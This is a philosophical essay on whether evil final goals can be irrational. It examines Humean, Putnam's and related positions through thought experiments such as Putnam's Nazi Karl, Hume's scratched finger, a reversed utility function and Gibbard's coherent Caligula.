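# Can Evil Goals Be Called Irrational?

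## What is being asked

Philosophers disagree about whether what people want can be irrational, or only how they go about getting it. The dispute concerns practical reason, which *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024) defines as the human capacity to settle, through reflection, what one is to do. Evil goals are a hard case because almost everyone is sure that something is wrong with a person who sets out to destroy a people, but far fewer are sure that the fault lies in his reasoning.

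In *Reason, Truth and History*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1981) discussed the problem through an imagined Nazi called Karl. Karl is intelligent, his plans fit together, and the suffering he causes does not trouble him. His side is winning, so a critic cannot warn him that things will end badly for him. He also has no other goal, such as being fair, that a critic could use to argue against his Nazism.

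### Three charges against Karl

A critic might call Karl immoral because his aims are monstrous and he wrongs people by pursuing them. A critic might instead say that Karl acts against good reasons, because his victims' pain and death count decisively against what he does, whether or not he gives them any weight. Or the critic might call him irrational, claiming that something has gone wrong in his thinking. People confuse these charges in ordinary talk, as when they call a massacre "insane" but mean that it is wicked, yet each charge needs its own support. Putnam held that we should first say that Karl's goals are monstrous, and only later, if at all, call him irrational.

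In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), the British philosopher Bernard Williams stressed the difference between immorality and irrationality. If a man will not do what a critic thinks he should, the critic can sensibly call him inconsiderate, cruel, selfish or imprudent. Some critics also want to say that the man has a reason to act otherwise, even if sound deliberation from what he cares about would not lead him to do so. Williams thought that these critics are implying that the man is irrational, and that they cannot justify the charge. He remarked that the trouble with people whose motives are purely egoistic "is not characteristically irrationality".

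Philippa Foot (1972) made the same point more sharply in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, where she wrote that a man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She later changed her mind about the theory behind this remark, writing in *Does Moral Subjectivism Rest on a Mistake?* that she had taken for granted that a person's reasons must rest on his desires. Someone could drop that assumption and still agree that a villain need not be inconsistent, by saying that the villain has reasons to stop but ignores them.

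A person can also act against good reasons without being irrational. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip retell a case from the philosopher John Broome in which Lois is about to eat fish that contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but Lois doesn't know it is there, and nobody would call her irrational for eating. Williams's own example is a man who wants a gin and tonic and pours himself petrol from a bottle he takes for gin. He has no reason to drink what is in the glass, but he acts rationally given what he believes.

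Lois and the gin drinker are each ignorant of a fact, but Karl knows that his victims suffer and die. A critic who says that he acts against good reasons must therefore explain how someone can know the relevant facts and still miss their force, and must then decide whether to call that failure irrational. In the clearest everyday cases of irrationality, people act against their own judgment. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a person who judges that she should go back to work on her conference paper but reads her mystery novel for another hour. Karl, as Putnam imagines him, has no such conflict between what he judges he should do and what he does.

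Not everyone accepts that the charge of immorality is separate from the charge about reasons. *Aretaic Appraisal and Practical Reasons* (Mason 2006) sets out a view on which calling someone unjust or deceitful already involves judging how he handles the reasons that bear on his actions. If that is right, a critic who calls Karl cruel is at least partly criticising him as a reasoner. Showing that Karl is irrational in the way the novel reader is would still take a further step.

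### Three questions about his goal

A critic who calls an evil goal irrational could mean several things. Is the goal irrational in itself? Must a person who holds it also hold irrational beliefs, or see people through distorted concepts? Would a more intelligent mind give it up? Writers often treat a yes to one of these questions as settling the others.

Suppose a town councillor wants to drive a minority out of his town and sincerely says that its members poison the wells, although the water board has tested the wells, found them clean and sent him the results. His belief is irrational. If nobody could hold his goal without some belief as bad as this one, the answer to the question about beliefs would be yes, but it would not follow that the goal itself is irrational. A baseball fan may believe on poor evidence that her team will win today, and nobody concludes that it is irrational of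 her to want the team to win.

Whether a cleverer councillor would give up the goal depends on how the goal and the belief hang together. If he wants the minority gone because he fears for the water, better thinking will remove the fear and the plan with it. If he took up the story about the wells because he already wanted them gone, a sharper mind may simply supply him with a better story. The answers can also come apart in the other direction. A goal might be irrational in itself and yet survive any increase in intelligence, if intelligence is skill at predicting and planning and the fault lies somewhere else. (The orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, concerns only the question about intelligence.)

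### Goals, reasons and concepts

A final goal is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something she wants as a means to something else. A woman takes Italian lessons so that she can talk with her grandmother. The lessons are an instrumental goal, and the conversation is a final goal if she wants it for no further purpose. If her grandmother turns out to speak only Sicilian, anyone can show the woman that she chose the wrong lessons. It is much less clear what would count as showing her that she is wrong to want the conversation, which is why the argument about Karl concerns final goals.

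In this report, a final goal is evil if it aims at grave harm to others, or if the person who pursues it knowingly accepts such harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* reports that Inga Clendinnen and Philip Cole want to abandon the concept because it cannot explain why people act as they do. That objection has force against people who offer "he was evil" as an explanation of what someone did, but it has little force here, where the word only identifies the goals under discussion.

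Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to one's goals and keeping one's preferences consistent, whatever the goals are. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for him to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps at all. A diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to fish and fish to soup has inconsistent preferences, because whichever of the three he chooses, he prefers another.

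Instrumental rationality applies to murderers too. Kiesewetter and Worsnip adapt a case from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, in which Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Jo is irrational, and could resolve this equally well by intending to use the cleaver or by giving up the murder. On a widely discussed reading, which Wallace and Kiesewetter describe, instrumental rationality requires only that means and ends fit together and leaves open which of them to change. On this reading, it neither favours giving up the murder nor justifies committing it.

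Substantive rationality is a standard for goals themselves as well as the means to them. Its defenders usually explain it as responding correctly to reasons. Kiesewetter and Worsnip give the example of a man who gambles his life savings on a horse race. His beliefs and intentions may be perfectly coherent, but people still call the bet irrational because there are such strong reasons against it. However, the gambler presumably also wants a roof over his head, so a critic can call the bet a poor way to get what he wants overall without judging any of his final goals. A clearer test needs someone whose other goals give a critic no grounds for objecting, and Karl is designed to be such a person.

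Some of this dispute may be about a word. Kiesewetter and Worsnip report that T. M. Scanlon and Broome, among others, use "rationality" only for coherence. These philosophers do not deny that a person can have most reason to do something, but they would not call him irrational just for failing to do it. Two critics could therefore agree that Karl is coherent and that his victims' suffering gives him decisive reason to stop, and differ only over whether to call him irrational. The disagreement with Williams is about whether Karl has a reason to stop at all. Williams denies that he does if nothing in Karl's motives could lead him to stop through sound deliberation.

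Philosophers agree more about what makes beliefs rational than about what makes goals rational. A rational belief fits the person's evidence as well as her other beliefs. Someone who thinks that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs and that she has just overcooked the eggs has contradicted herself. Someone who believes in astrology may not have contradicted herself, but her belief is still irrational because the evidence is against it. Kiesewetter and Worsnip call this the orthodox view among philosophers who study knowledge and belief, and note that few now defend the view that rational belief requires only coherence. This helps explain the strategy of Karl's critics. Using a standard beyond consistency is less controversial for beliefs than for goals, so a critic who can't show that Karl's goals are irrational has a motive to examine his beliefs.

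Beliefs are made of concepts, and some concepts both describe and evaluate. Calling a colleague considerate describes her (she asks before she opens the window) and also praises her. Philosophers call such concepts thick, and Putnam calls them "moral-descriptive". Other examples are "cruel", "compassionate" and "fair". The concepts a person or a culture uses to sort and describe the world make up a conceptual scheme. A gardener sorts the plants in a bed into vegetables, flowers and weeds, while a botanist sorts them by family and has no use for "weed". Neither is mistaken. But a forager whose scheme did not separate poisonous mushrooms from safe ones would be badly served by it, even if everything he said were true. So we can ask whether a scheme, like a belief, is a good one, and the question becomes pressing when we are sorting people.

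### Malicious, ideological and indifferent goals

Three men burn down the same village. The first wants the villagers to suffer for its own sake. The second believes that his nation can flourish only if the villagers are gone. The third wants to dig a mine on the site and does not care what happens to the villagers. The first man's goal is malicious, the second's is ideological and the third's is indifferent.

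A critic would need a very different argument against each of these men. The ideologue has a justification, and a critic might argue that the nation would not flourish or that what he calls flourishing is worth nothing. The mine owner offers no justification and bears no grudge. He would leave the village alone if someone showed him a richer seam elsewhere, and the complaint against him is that he has failed to consider something. The malicious man needs no theory about the villagers, and no other site would satisfy him. He may also have to understand his victims rather well to hurt them, which makes him the hardest of the three to accuse of getting the facts wrong.

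Barry's *Wickedness Redux* reviews two typologies of wickedness, by Stanley Benn and Ronald Milo, that draw similar distinctions. Benn's "conscientious" wickedness, the ruthless pursuit of something the person believes is morally good, comes close to the ideological case. Two other types resemble the mine owner: Benn's self-centred person, who measures what is good by reference to himself, his family or his country, and Milo's morally indifferent person, who knows that he does wrong and feels no remorse. Benn and Milo both reserve their harshest judgement for someone who, like Milton's Satan, knowingly does evil for its own sake.

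Barry doubts that this satanic figure fits many real people. He notes that Franz Stangl, who commanded the Treblinka death camp, said he had acted in order to survive, and that Hannah Arendt found little in Adolf Eichmann beyond concern for his own career. Stangl's account deserves some suspicion, since he had a strong motive to deny malice. Barry's doubt also doesn't cover all malice, because a malicious person need only want somebody to suffer and doesn't have to want his act to be wrong, as the satanic figure does. The philosopher Marcus Singer includes sadists in a list of evil people that Barry thinks contains many plausible examples, and a sadist may never think about the wrongness of what he does. Malice of this simpler kind does exist, even if ideology and indifference have killed more people.

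### Four positions

There are four main positions on whether such goals are irrational. They don't always conflict, since someone who thinks that no goal is irrational in itself can still agree that Karl believes a lot of nonsense.

The Humean position, named after David Hume, is that we can use reason to criticise a person's beliefs, his means and how well his goals fit together, but no final goal is irrational in itself. Putnam holds that evil goals should be called irrational because people who pursue them end up arguing badly or describing people in a distorted way. The Kantian position, named after Immanuel Kant, is that anyone who wills anything commits himself to principles that an evil will violates, so an evil will contradicts itself. On the value-based position, the task of practical reason is to understand what is worth pursuing and respond to it, and a person with an evil goal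 has made a mistake about value.

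## The view that goals are neither rational nor irrational

The Humean case starts from the claim that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion, Hume's word for any desire or emotion. He set out to prove this in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). If he was right, a critic could reason perfectly with Karl without changing what Karl wanted.

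### Hume's argument

Hume thought that people reason either about relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or about causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what sum will settle his debt. Someone who discovers that a well carries disease will stop drinking from it if he cares about his health, but not otherwise. In both cases, the person acts because of something he already wants, and his reasoning only directs the action.

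Hume inferred from this that reason cannot hold back a passion either. Only an opposing motive could do that, and if reason could produce one, reason alone could also move someone to act. His line that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions" states this conclusion and is not advice to act on impulse.

Another argument, from Hume, is that reasoning can't show a passion to be mistaken, because a passion doesn't represent anything. A belief represents how things are, and it is false if things are otherwise. But Hume wrote that his anger no more refers to something beyond itself than his being thirsty or over five feet tall does, so it can't disagree with the facts.

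This argument goes too far, because emotions and desires can be about things. A woman can be angry with her brother for selling the family house, and a man can want a particular village to burn. Later philosophers have repaired the argument with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective has written "butter" and the basket contains margarine, he should correct his record. But if the shopper's list says "butter", crossing out the word doesn't fix the mistake. Beliefs are like the detective's record and desires are like the shopping list, so a desire for a village to burn isn't mistaken just because the village is still standing. The repaired argument also requires the assumption that wanting something involves no claim about its value that could turn out to be false.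 Philosophers who think that people always see what they want as good in some respect reject that assumption.

Hume allowed that people can call a passion unreasonable when a man fears or hopes for something that doesn't exist, or when he chooses means that won't achieve what he wants. Even then, Hume said, it is strictly the judgment that is at fault. If someone longs for a fruit because he thinks it's delicious, and a friend convinces him that it isn't, he readily stops longing for it.

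Without such a mistake, a preference does not go against reason. In his best-known example, Hume says this is true even of a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. He meant that the man could have this preference without being wrong about anything, not that the preference was good or normal. If the man preferred the end of the world because he believed the scratch would give him a fatal infection, we could criticize that belief, but if he simply dislikes being scratched that much, an argument has nothing to correct.

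Two of Hume's other examples get less attention. He wrote that it would be no more contrary to reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness, so the argument gives no special support to selfishness. He also wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer a good he admits is the lesser one. This is more permissive than the view of most people who now call themselves Humeans, since they usually accept that a person's preferences should at least be consistent.

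Hume also had an explanation for why so many people feel that reason itself forbids a massacre. He thought that some passions, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reasoning. On this account, a bystander who says that the massacre offends her reason is really describing her benevolence. But the explanation can't support his argument, because someone who thinks that people can perceive value would also expect the bystander to feel this way.

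He also admitted to malice. When someone injured him, he wrote, he often felt a resentment that made him want the other person to suffer, regardless of any advantage to himself. An ordinary man can therefore have harming somebody as a final goal, and a friend could not remove that goal by showing him that revenge wouldn't benefit him.

### Consistent preferences and their exact reverse

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard account of consistent preference under risk in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first published in 1944. They considered an agent who chooses between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. (A certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one result.) In the form now usual, their axioms are these:

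1. Completeness: given any two lotteries A and B, the agent prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
3. Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
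4. Independence: she ranks A at least as high as B exactly when she ranks "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as high as "B with probability p, otherwise C", for any C and any p above zero.

By the representation theorem, an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if we can assign a number, u, to each outcome so that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. To get a lottery's expected utility, we multiply the u of each outcome by its probability and add the results. Once we have chosen a zero and a unit, her preferences fix all the other numbers. The numbers summarise her preferences, and the theorem doesn't imply that she does any calculations or that u measures happiness or moral worth.

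A second agent could reverse all her preferences, preferring B to A whenever she prefers A to B. He can compare any two lotteries because she can. If he ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, then she ranks C at least as high as B and B at least as high as A. By transitivity she ranks C at least as high as A, so he ranks A at least as high as C. His preferences are continuous because his indifference points are the same as hers. Independence holds because mixing the same third lottery into two options never changes her ranking of them, and so never changes his. He satisfies all four axioms, and we can represent his preferences by putting a minus sign in front of each of her numbers.

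Suppose that a village may flourish, be poor or suffer a massacre. The first agent is benevolent and assigns these outcomes utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0, so she is indifferent between certain poverty and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of flourishing and a 40 per cent chance of massacre. (A kind person would surely put poverty much closer to flourishing, perhaps at 0.99, but 0.6 keeps the arithmetic simple.) The second agent has the reverse preferences and assigns the outcomes −1, −0.6 and 0. Each must choose between certain poverty for the village and a gamble in which it either flourishes or suffers the massacre.

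| Chance of flourishing in the gamble | Value of the gamble to her (certain poverty: 0.6) | Her choice | Value of the gamble to him (certain poverty: −0.6) | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | gamble | −0.9 | certain poverty |
| 60% | 0.6 | indifferent | −0.6 | indifferent |
| 30% | 0.3 | certain poverty | −0.3 | gamble |

When flourishing is very likely, he chooses poverty, because a 10 per cent chance of a massacre isn't worth the risk that the village will do well. When the massacre becomes likely enough, he gambles. He believes the same probabilities as she does and uses them correctly. The minus signs don't indicate a defect either. Adding 1 to each of his numbers leaves his choices unchanged and gives the massacre 1, poverty 0.4 and flourishing 0. Nothing in the form of these figures distinguishes him from anyone else.

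The axioms do rule out some people's preferences. Suppose a warlord would rather burn the mill than the bridge, the bridge than the church, and the church than the mill. He plans to burn the mill. His captain offers to switch the target to the church for a silver coin, and he pays because he prefers that target. He pays a second coin to switch to the bridge and a third to switch back to the mill. He now has his original plan and three fewer coins. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

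A warlord who foresaw the whole sequence of trades might refuse the first one, so the money pump is better as an illustration of what is wrong with cyclic preferences than as a proof. If he accepts the criticism, he can remove the cycle by reversing any one of the three preferences. He will then burn a building without paying for the extra trades, so he plans better but the town is no safer.

Philosophers disagree about the axioms themselves. A benevolent agent might refuse any gamble that included a massacre, however small the chance, and so break the continuity axiom, yet few people would call her irrational for it. Dropping an axiom is no help to Karl's critics, though, because it lets in more preferences and keeps out none. They need an additional requirement that the benevolent agent meets and her reverse does not, and they can't derive it from these four, which both agents meet. (Whether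 an intelligent mind could actually have the reversed preferences is a separate matter, and it is the one that Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns.)

### Reasons that begin with what a person cares about

Someone could accept all this and still say that Karl has a reason to stop, whatever he prefers. Bernard Williams argued against this kind of reply in *Internal and External Reasons*. He claimed that a person has a reason to do something only if he could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from his existing motives. He counted as motives not only desires but also loyalties, long-term projects, emotional habits and ways of judging people.

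Williams also took a broad view of deliberation. It includes correcting false beliefs, as with the man who mistakes petrol for gin, and finding the easiest means to an end. It also includes fitting two plans into one week, deciding which of two aims matters more, and working out what would make for an enjoyable evening. Imagination is part of it too. A man who thinks he wants to live alone on an island may picture a wet February there and no longer want to. Another may think of a new possibility and discover that he wants it. Williams accepted that this leaves no sharp boundary to what a person has reason to do, since nobody can say in advance how imagination will change his desires.

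Williams's main example comes from Henry James's story about Owen Wingrave. Owen's family tell him that he must join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers and the family's pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life, and enlisting would serve nothing he cares about. His family still think he has a reason to enlist, the kind Williams called an external reason.

As Kogelmann summarises it, Williams's argument against external reasons is that a reason must be able to explain what an agent does, and external reasons can't. As long as Owen doesn't care about family pride, the supposed reason explains nothing he does. If he came to believe in it and enlisted, his new belief would explain his enlisting, but we would then want to know how he came to hold it. A defender of external reasons has to say that Owen could reach this belief by thinking about the matter correctly,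 without starting from anything he already cares about. Williams could not see what such thinking would be, and he suspected that people who insist on external reasons are often bluffing.

James's story makes it easy to side with Williams, because Owen's family are bullies. Williams's later essay *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame* has a harder case. A man treats his wife badly. A critic tells him that he has a reason to be nicer to her, and when he asks what it is, the critic answers that she is his wife. The man says he doesn't care, and after more attempts to persuade him, it is clear that he means it. Williams again thought the critic could call the man selfish or brutal, but was not entitled to add that he has a reason to behave better and is failing to see it.

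Telling a husband that he has a reason to be kinder may still do some good. Many people want the respect of those they respect, so blame can influence them. The husband may start to care what the speaker thinks of him, and then he does have a reason to be kinder. Karl, by design, does not care about a critic's good opinion, at least when the critic objects to what he is doing.

### Caligula and Hitler

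The reversed agent is only a list of preferences, but Allan Gibbard and Sharon Street have discussed an imaginary person much like him. Gibbard's *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), a discussion of Christine Korsgaard's lectures on Kantian ethics, introduced a Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer, and whose aims and beliefs are ideally coherent. Korsgaard replied to Hume that even taking the means to one's ends requires a principle that desires alone can't supply. She also thinks that anyone who reflects consistently on his own agency will arrive at moral requirements. If Caligula can reflect as consistently as anyone and still choose torture, consistency isn't enough to make a person moral.

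Street accepts that such a Caligula is possible, and defends the wider claim in a paper named after Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't mind pain if it falls on a future Tuesday. She holds that what a person has reason to do depends on the values he starts from and on what follows from them. On her view, Caligula therefore has reason to torture people. This goes further than Hume, who said only that such a man makes no mistake of reason. One could agree with Hume and still deny that the man's cruelty gives him a reason to do anything. Many philosophers see Street's conclusion as a refutation of her theory.

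Street's defence is that we misjudge the case because we picture a human being. The historical Caligula presumably wanted people to admire him, feared assassins and was fond of somebody, and a critic could have used any of those concerns to argue that he had a reason to stop. An ideally coherent Caligula has no such concerns that conflict with his main aim, and each of his judgments survives scrutiny in light of all the others. Street thinks that once we imagine him in detail, we become less sure that he must have a reason to stop. She seems right about how unlike us he would be, but it is less clear that his strangeness supports her conclusion, since people's intuitions about very alien minds may be less reliable. She adds that his reasons to torture people don't weaken everyone else's reasons to lock him up.

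The American philosopher Gilbert Harman applied a similar view to Hitler in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975). He distinguished two sorts of moral judgment. He called it an inner judgment when we say that someone ought not to have done something, or that it was wrong of him to do it. Such a judgment implies that he had reasons against it that could have moved him, and that we endorse those reasons. Calling someone evil, a traitor or an enemy implies neither.

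One of Harman's examples is a contented employee of a company of assassins. He was raised to honour the members of "the family" and despise everyone else, and his current job is to kill a bank manager called Ortcutt. He would only laugh at a moral argument against it. Harman thought it a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to kill Ortcutt. On his view, we can still say that the man ought to go in by the back door, if we mean that this would be the more rational way to do the job, and we can say that it is terrible that the company's members go around killing people.

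Harman also noticed that it sounds too weak to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews. He used a comparison with Stalin to show that the scale of the crime doesn't explain this. Someone with a favourable view of Stalin might think that he foresaw millions of deaths, dreaded them, and went ahead in anguish because he believed that the alternative was worse. It doesn't sound odd to say that this Stalin ought not to have done it, although he too killed on a vast scale. Harman concluded that the judgment sounds odd in Hitler's case because we think the considerations we would put to him could not have moved him. We can still call Hitler evil and say that what he did was wrong.

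Harman then said that there might have been no reason at all for Hitler not to give the order. This is the most quoted part of the paper, and it is an assumption. He wrote that he was assuming that being rational isn't enough to give a person the relevant motives, that he was setting the Kantian approach aside as incorrect, and that a full discussion would have to wait.

Harman gave more of an argument in *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978). He proposed that a person has a conclusive reason to act if and only if some sound practical reasoning would end in a decision to act, and the person could go through that reasoning if he knew the facts and were clever and rational enough. A moral demand therefore applies to someone only if he accepts it, or would accept it but for ignorance, a failure to think something through or a non-moral defect of mind such as confusion. Harman was inclined to think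 that some professional criminals reject the demand not to kill without any such ignorance or defect. He knew that other philosophers disagreed, but found their arguments unconvincing.

William Frankena answered the first step by suggesting that the word "reason" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is one that can get a person to act, while a justifying reason is a reason to think that he ought to. The killer could lack a motivating reason but have a justifying one. Harman replied that nobody had produced independent evidence of this ambiguity, and that the distinction is circular because to think that one ought to do something is already to think that one has reasons to do it. The circularity is a problem only for someone who wants to define justifying reasons in simpler terms. A philosopher can instead treat the idea of a consideration counting against an act as basic and leave it undefined,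 in which case only Harman's objection about missing evidence remains.

Hitler is also an awkward example for Harman because he believed in a Jewish conspiracy that did not exist. By Harman's test, a man who rejects a demand only because he is ignorant of the facts is still subject to it, so we would need to know whether Hitler would have given up his aim if he had stopped believing in the conspiracy. The contented assassin is a clearer example because he has no theory about Ortcutt.

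### How much criticism of goals the view allows

Humeans can criticise many evil goals through the beliefs behind them, as with the councillor who fears for the town's water. The same may be true of many goals that seem to be final. A man who says he wants his nation's enemies destroyed may never have asked himself whether he would still want this if they were harmless, so his goal may depend on a belief that they are dangerous.

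Humeans can also criticize a goal that depends on a failure of imagination. The mine owner who burns a village may never have imagined what it is like to be caught in the fire. If he has ordinary sympathies, imagining it properly would arouse them, so on Williams's account he had a reason to spare the village all along. The philosopher Richard Brandt turned this idea into a test. He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind.

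But vivid thinking doesn't affect everyone in the same way. A man who enjoys other people's pain may find that his desire grows stronger the more clearly he pictures it. Whether imagining the villagers leads someone to spare them depends on what he already cares about. Most real persecutors probably do have some sympathy that a critic could reach, though reason doesn't require them to have it. Putnam's description of Karl rules out such sympathy.

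The more basic doubt is whether rationality requires more than consistency. The reversed utility function proves that the axioms permit a preference for massacre, but to conclude that reason permits it too, one must already assume that any consistent preference is rational. Few philosophers think consistency is enough to make beliefs rational, so Humeans need to explain why it should be enough for goals.

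Defenders of this view can answer that evidence counts against a belief in astrology because there is a fact about what the planets do. A final goal isn't meant to match any fact, so nothing could be evidence for or against it. This is Anscombe's version of Hume's argument again, and it gives a principled reason to treat beliefs and final goals differently. But it will persuade only people who already doubt that there are facts about what is worth wanting.

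John Broome raised a different difficulty in *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993). His character Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But if the choice is between home and the mountains, he prefers the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences look cyclical, but Maurice denies that they are. He says that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

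His explanation sounds reasonable, but anyone can distinguish outcomes in this way. The warlord could say that burning the mill after rejecting the bridge and burning it after rejecting the church are different outcomes, and then no pattern of choice would count as inconsistent. To prevent this, we have to say which differences a person can rationally care about, which means judging the content of his preferences. Broome concluded that a Humean who wants to keep requirements of consistency must accept some requirements on what people prefer.

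A Humean might concede this and give up very little. The standard the warlord fails could be quite weak, for example that it is irrational to care about a difference when one can say nothing about why it matters. Karl would meet that standard, since he can say a great deal about why he prefers one outcome to another. But anyone who makes the concession can no longer reject a criticism of Karl's goals merely because it is substantive.

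Harman faces a related choice in his version of the view. He needs it to be true both that a moral demand binds only those who could rationally accept it and that people can rationally accept quite different demands. Teaching notes on his paper, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, raise the question of whether both claims remain plausible once we decide what rationality is. If it is only consistency, a consistent killer is easy to imagine, but it is hard to see why being consistent should release him from the demand not to kill. If it is more than consistency, it is more plausible that demands bind only those who could rationally accept them, but Harman can no longer assume that his professional criminals are rational without examining them by this fuller standard.

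### What a Humean can say against Karl

A Humean can call Karl monstrous and cruel, and mean it as fully as anyone else does. She can also say that his victims have every reason to resist him, and the rest of us every reason to help them. But she can't say that he is ignoring a reason to stop, or that better reasoning would change his aims.

This has an uncomfortable consequence for blame. *A 'Parallel Arguments' Response to Harman's Case for Appraiser Relativism* suggests that Harman's portraits of Hitler and Stalin show at most that we can't rightly blame someone for an act that nothing in his psychology gave him a reason to avoid. If so, we can blame a killer who still has a trace of sympathy, but not one who has got rid of it all. Harman would answer that we can still call the second man evil, and that this is harsher than blaming him. Those who find this answer unsatisfying usually want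 to hold Karl responsible for failing to respond to his victims' pain, but on Harman's view their pain gives Karl no reason to respond, so not responding isn't a failure.

Karl can also make most of these criticisms of his critics. He may call them weak or contemptible with equal sincerity, and consistency favors neither side. The exception is criticism of either side's factual beliefs. Humeans have always allowed that reason can judge these, and Karl presumably has some about the people he is killing.

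## Putnam's argument from false arguments and distorted descriptions

Humeans accept that we can criticize Karl's beliefs as irrational. In *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam suggested that a discussion of Karl's rationality should examine his beliefs and arguments before his goals. But he thought that this criticism would eventually extend to the goals.

Putnam spread the argument over several chapters. Put in order, it goes like this:

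1. A rational account of a situation must be adequate as well as true, which means that it must answer the questions that matter.
2. Which questions matter, and which concepts we need to answer them, depends partly on our values.
3. To describe one another adequately, we need moral-descriptive concepts such as "considerate" and "fair".
4. Someone who pursues Nazi goals either tries to justify them in ordinary moral terms or gives those terms up.
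5. If he tries to justify them, he will assert falsehoods and argue badly.
6. If he gives up the ordinary terms, he will describe people inadequately.
7. A goal is irrational if anyone who accepts and pursues it will be led into one of these failures.
8. Karl's goals are therefore irrational.

Putnam prepared the claims about description on pages 137 to 141 and applied them to Karl on pages 211 to 214.

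### Describing a room and describing a person

A person can say only true things about a room and still describe it badly. Putnam's example is a visitor who has no concepts of table and chair. Even if everything she reports about the wood, the colours and the shapes is correct, a host who wants to know whether he can seat six people for dinner won't find out from her.

Putnam counted adequacy and relevance as part of rationality because a description can be true and still leave out what matters. Nobody could state every truth about a room, so anyone who describes one has to select. A doctor who records the pattern on a patient's pyjamas and omits his fever has written nothing false, but she has not thought well about her patient. What belongs in the notes depends on what doctors and patients care about, so people draw on their values even when they are only describing something.

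Putnam made the same point about people with the example of Jones, who is inconsiderate. He thought that facts and values look easy to separate only while we imagine the facts in the language of physics or bureaucracy, and the values as bare verdicts such as "good" and "bad". That Jones is inconsiderate is a fact that a prospective flatmate would want to know, and she could not get it from a record of his height, income and daily movements. (Philosophers dispute whether we can split such words into a neutral description and an attitude, but Putnam needs only the claim that people without the concept would miss something about Jones.)

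Putnam's main example is an imaginary society of "super-Benthamites", named after Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who judged actions by the pleasure and pain they cause. They live in Australia and agree with us about history, geography and science. They can measure pleasure exactly and always do whatever will produce the largest total. When they are certain of the consequences, they are willing to torture a small child for the slightest gain in the total, after subtracting the child's suffering.

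Putnam argued that our disagreement with the super-Benthamites, which at first seems to be only about values, would come to include the facts. Super-Benthamites often have to lie to increase the general pleasure, and they don't consider this dishonest. Over time, they come to use the words "honest" and "considerate" very differently from us. If a clerk promises a widow that he will look after her savings and then gives them to a larger family that will enjoy them more, his neighbours will call him honest and considerate, while we will call him a thief. The super-Benthamites will also invent exact terms for kinds of pleasure that we have no words for.

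Putnam concluded that we could not accept the super-Benthamites' account of human affairs as adequate, even if every statement in it were true, and he attributed the inadequacy to their conception of a good human life. The example is useful because they are neither hateful nor ignorant of science. But he also accepted that they would find our descriptions inadequate, which leaves open why our complaint should count for more than theirs.

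The super-Benthamites may also have lost less than Putnam suggests. A super-Benthamite historian could learn how we use "honest" and apply it correctly to the clerk, as an anthropologist learns the words of the people she studies. Putnam's claim is more plausible about a culture than about every individual in it.

### Why Putnam hesitated to call a way of life irrational

Putnam did not think that every bad or limited way of life is irrational. On pages 168 to 173 he discussed "pig-men", imagined people who are content with a life that most of us would think fit only for pigs. Suppose one of them wants to eat, drink and sleep, and succeeds. We can explain why we would hate to live like that, but we would appeal to things he doesn't want, such as friendship, music and discovery, so it is hard to point to a mistake he has made.

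If Putnam had called every unattractive goal irrational, "irrational" would have meant no more than "unattractive". He therefore looked for a fault in Karl's thinking that the pig-man does not share.

The pig-man may be open to the same charge. He has no use for words like "elegant" or "profound", so his description of a string quartet will be inadequate by our standards. Putnam could answer that the pig-man doesn't need to describe string quartets, whereas everyone has to deal with other people. Karl must decide whom to trust and promote, and he will want to know who is likely to hide a neighbour in the attic. A way of describing people that leaves out their compassion and fairness would serve even him poorly. This is the best reason for treating the two cases differently, but it depends on Karl actually losing those concepts.

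### What Karl can say for himself

Suppose Karl claims his goals are morally right, as most actual Nazis did. Putnam replies that Karl will then talk rubbish. Karl will say that a Jewish conspiracy runs the democracies, which is false, and that "Aryans" have a duty to subjugate other races, for which he has no good argument. Putnam means good by the standards of ordinary moral discussion, which he thinks it fair to apply because Karl is trying to justify himself within that discussion.

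Karl could instead reject ordinary moral notions altogether. Putnam argued that a culture doing this would lose the ability to describe personal relations and political events adequately and clearly. If it replaced our notions with those of a monstrous outlook, he wrote, its picture of people and their dealings with one another would be "inadequate, unperspicuous, repulsive".

Putnam thought a Nazi might still remember what "compassionate" and "just" mean but not use these words in living his life. He compared such a Nazi to a scholar who understands the medieval notion of chivalry. The scholar can explain which knights were chivalrous, but he doesn't choose his friends or judge his colleagues by their chivalry.

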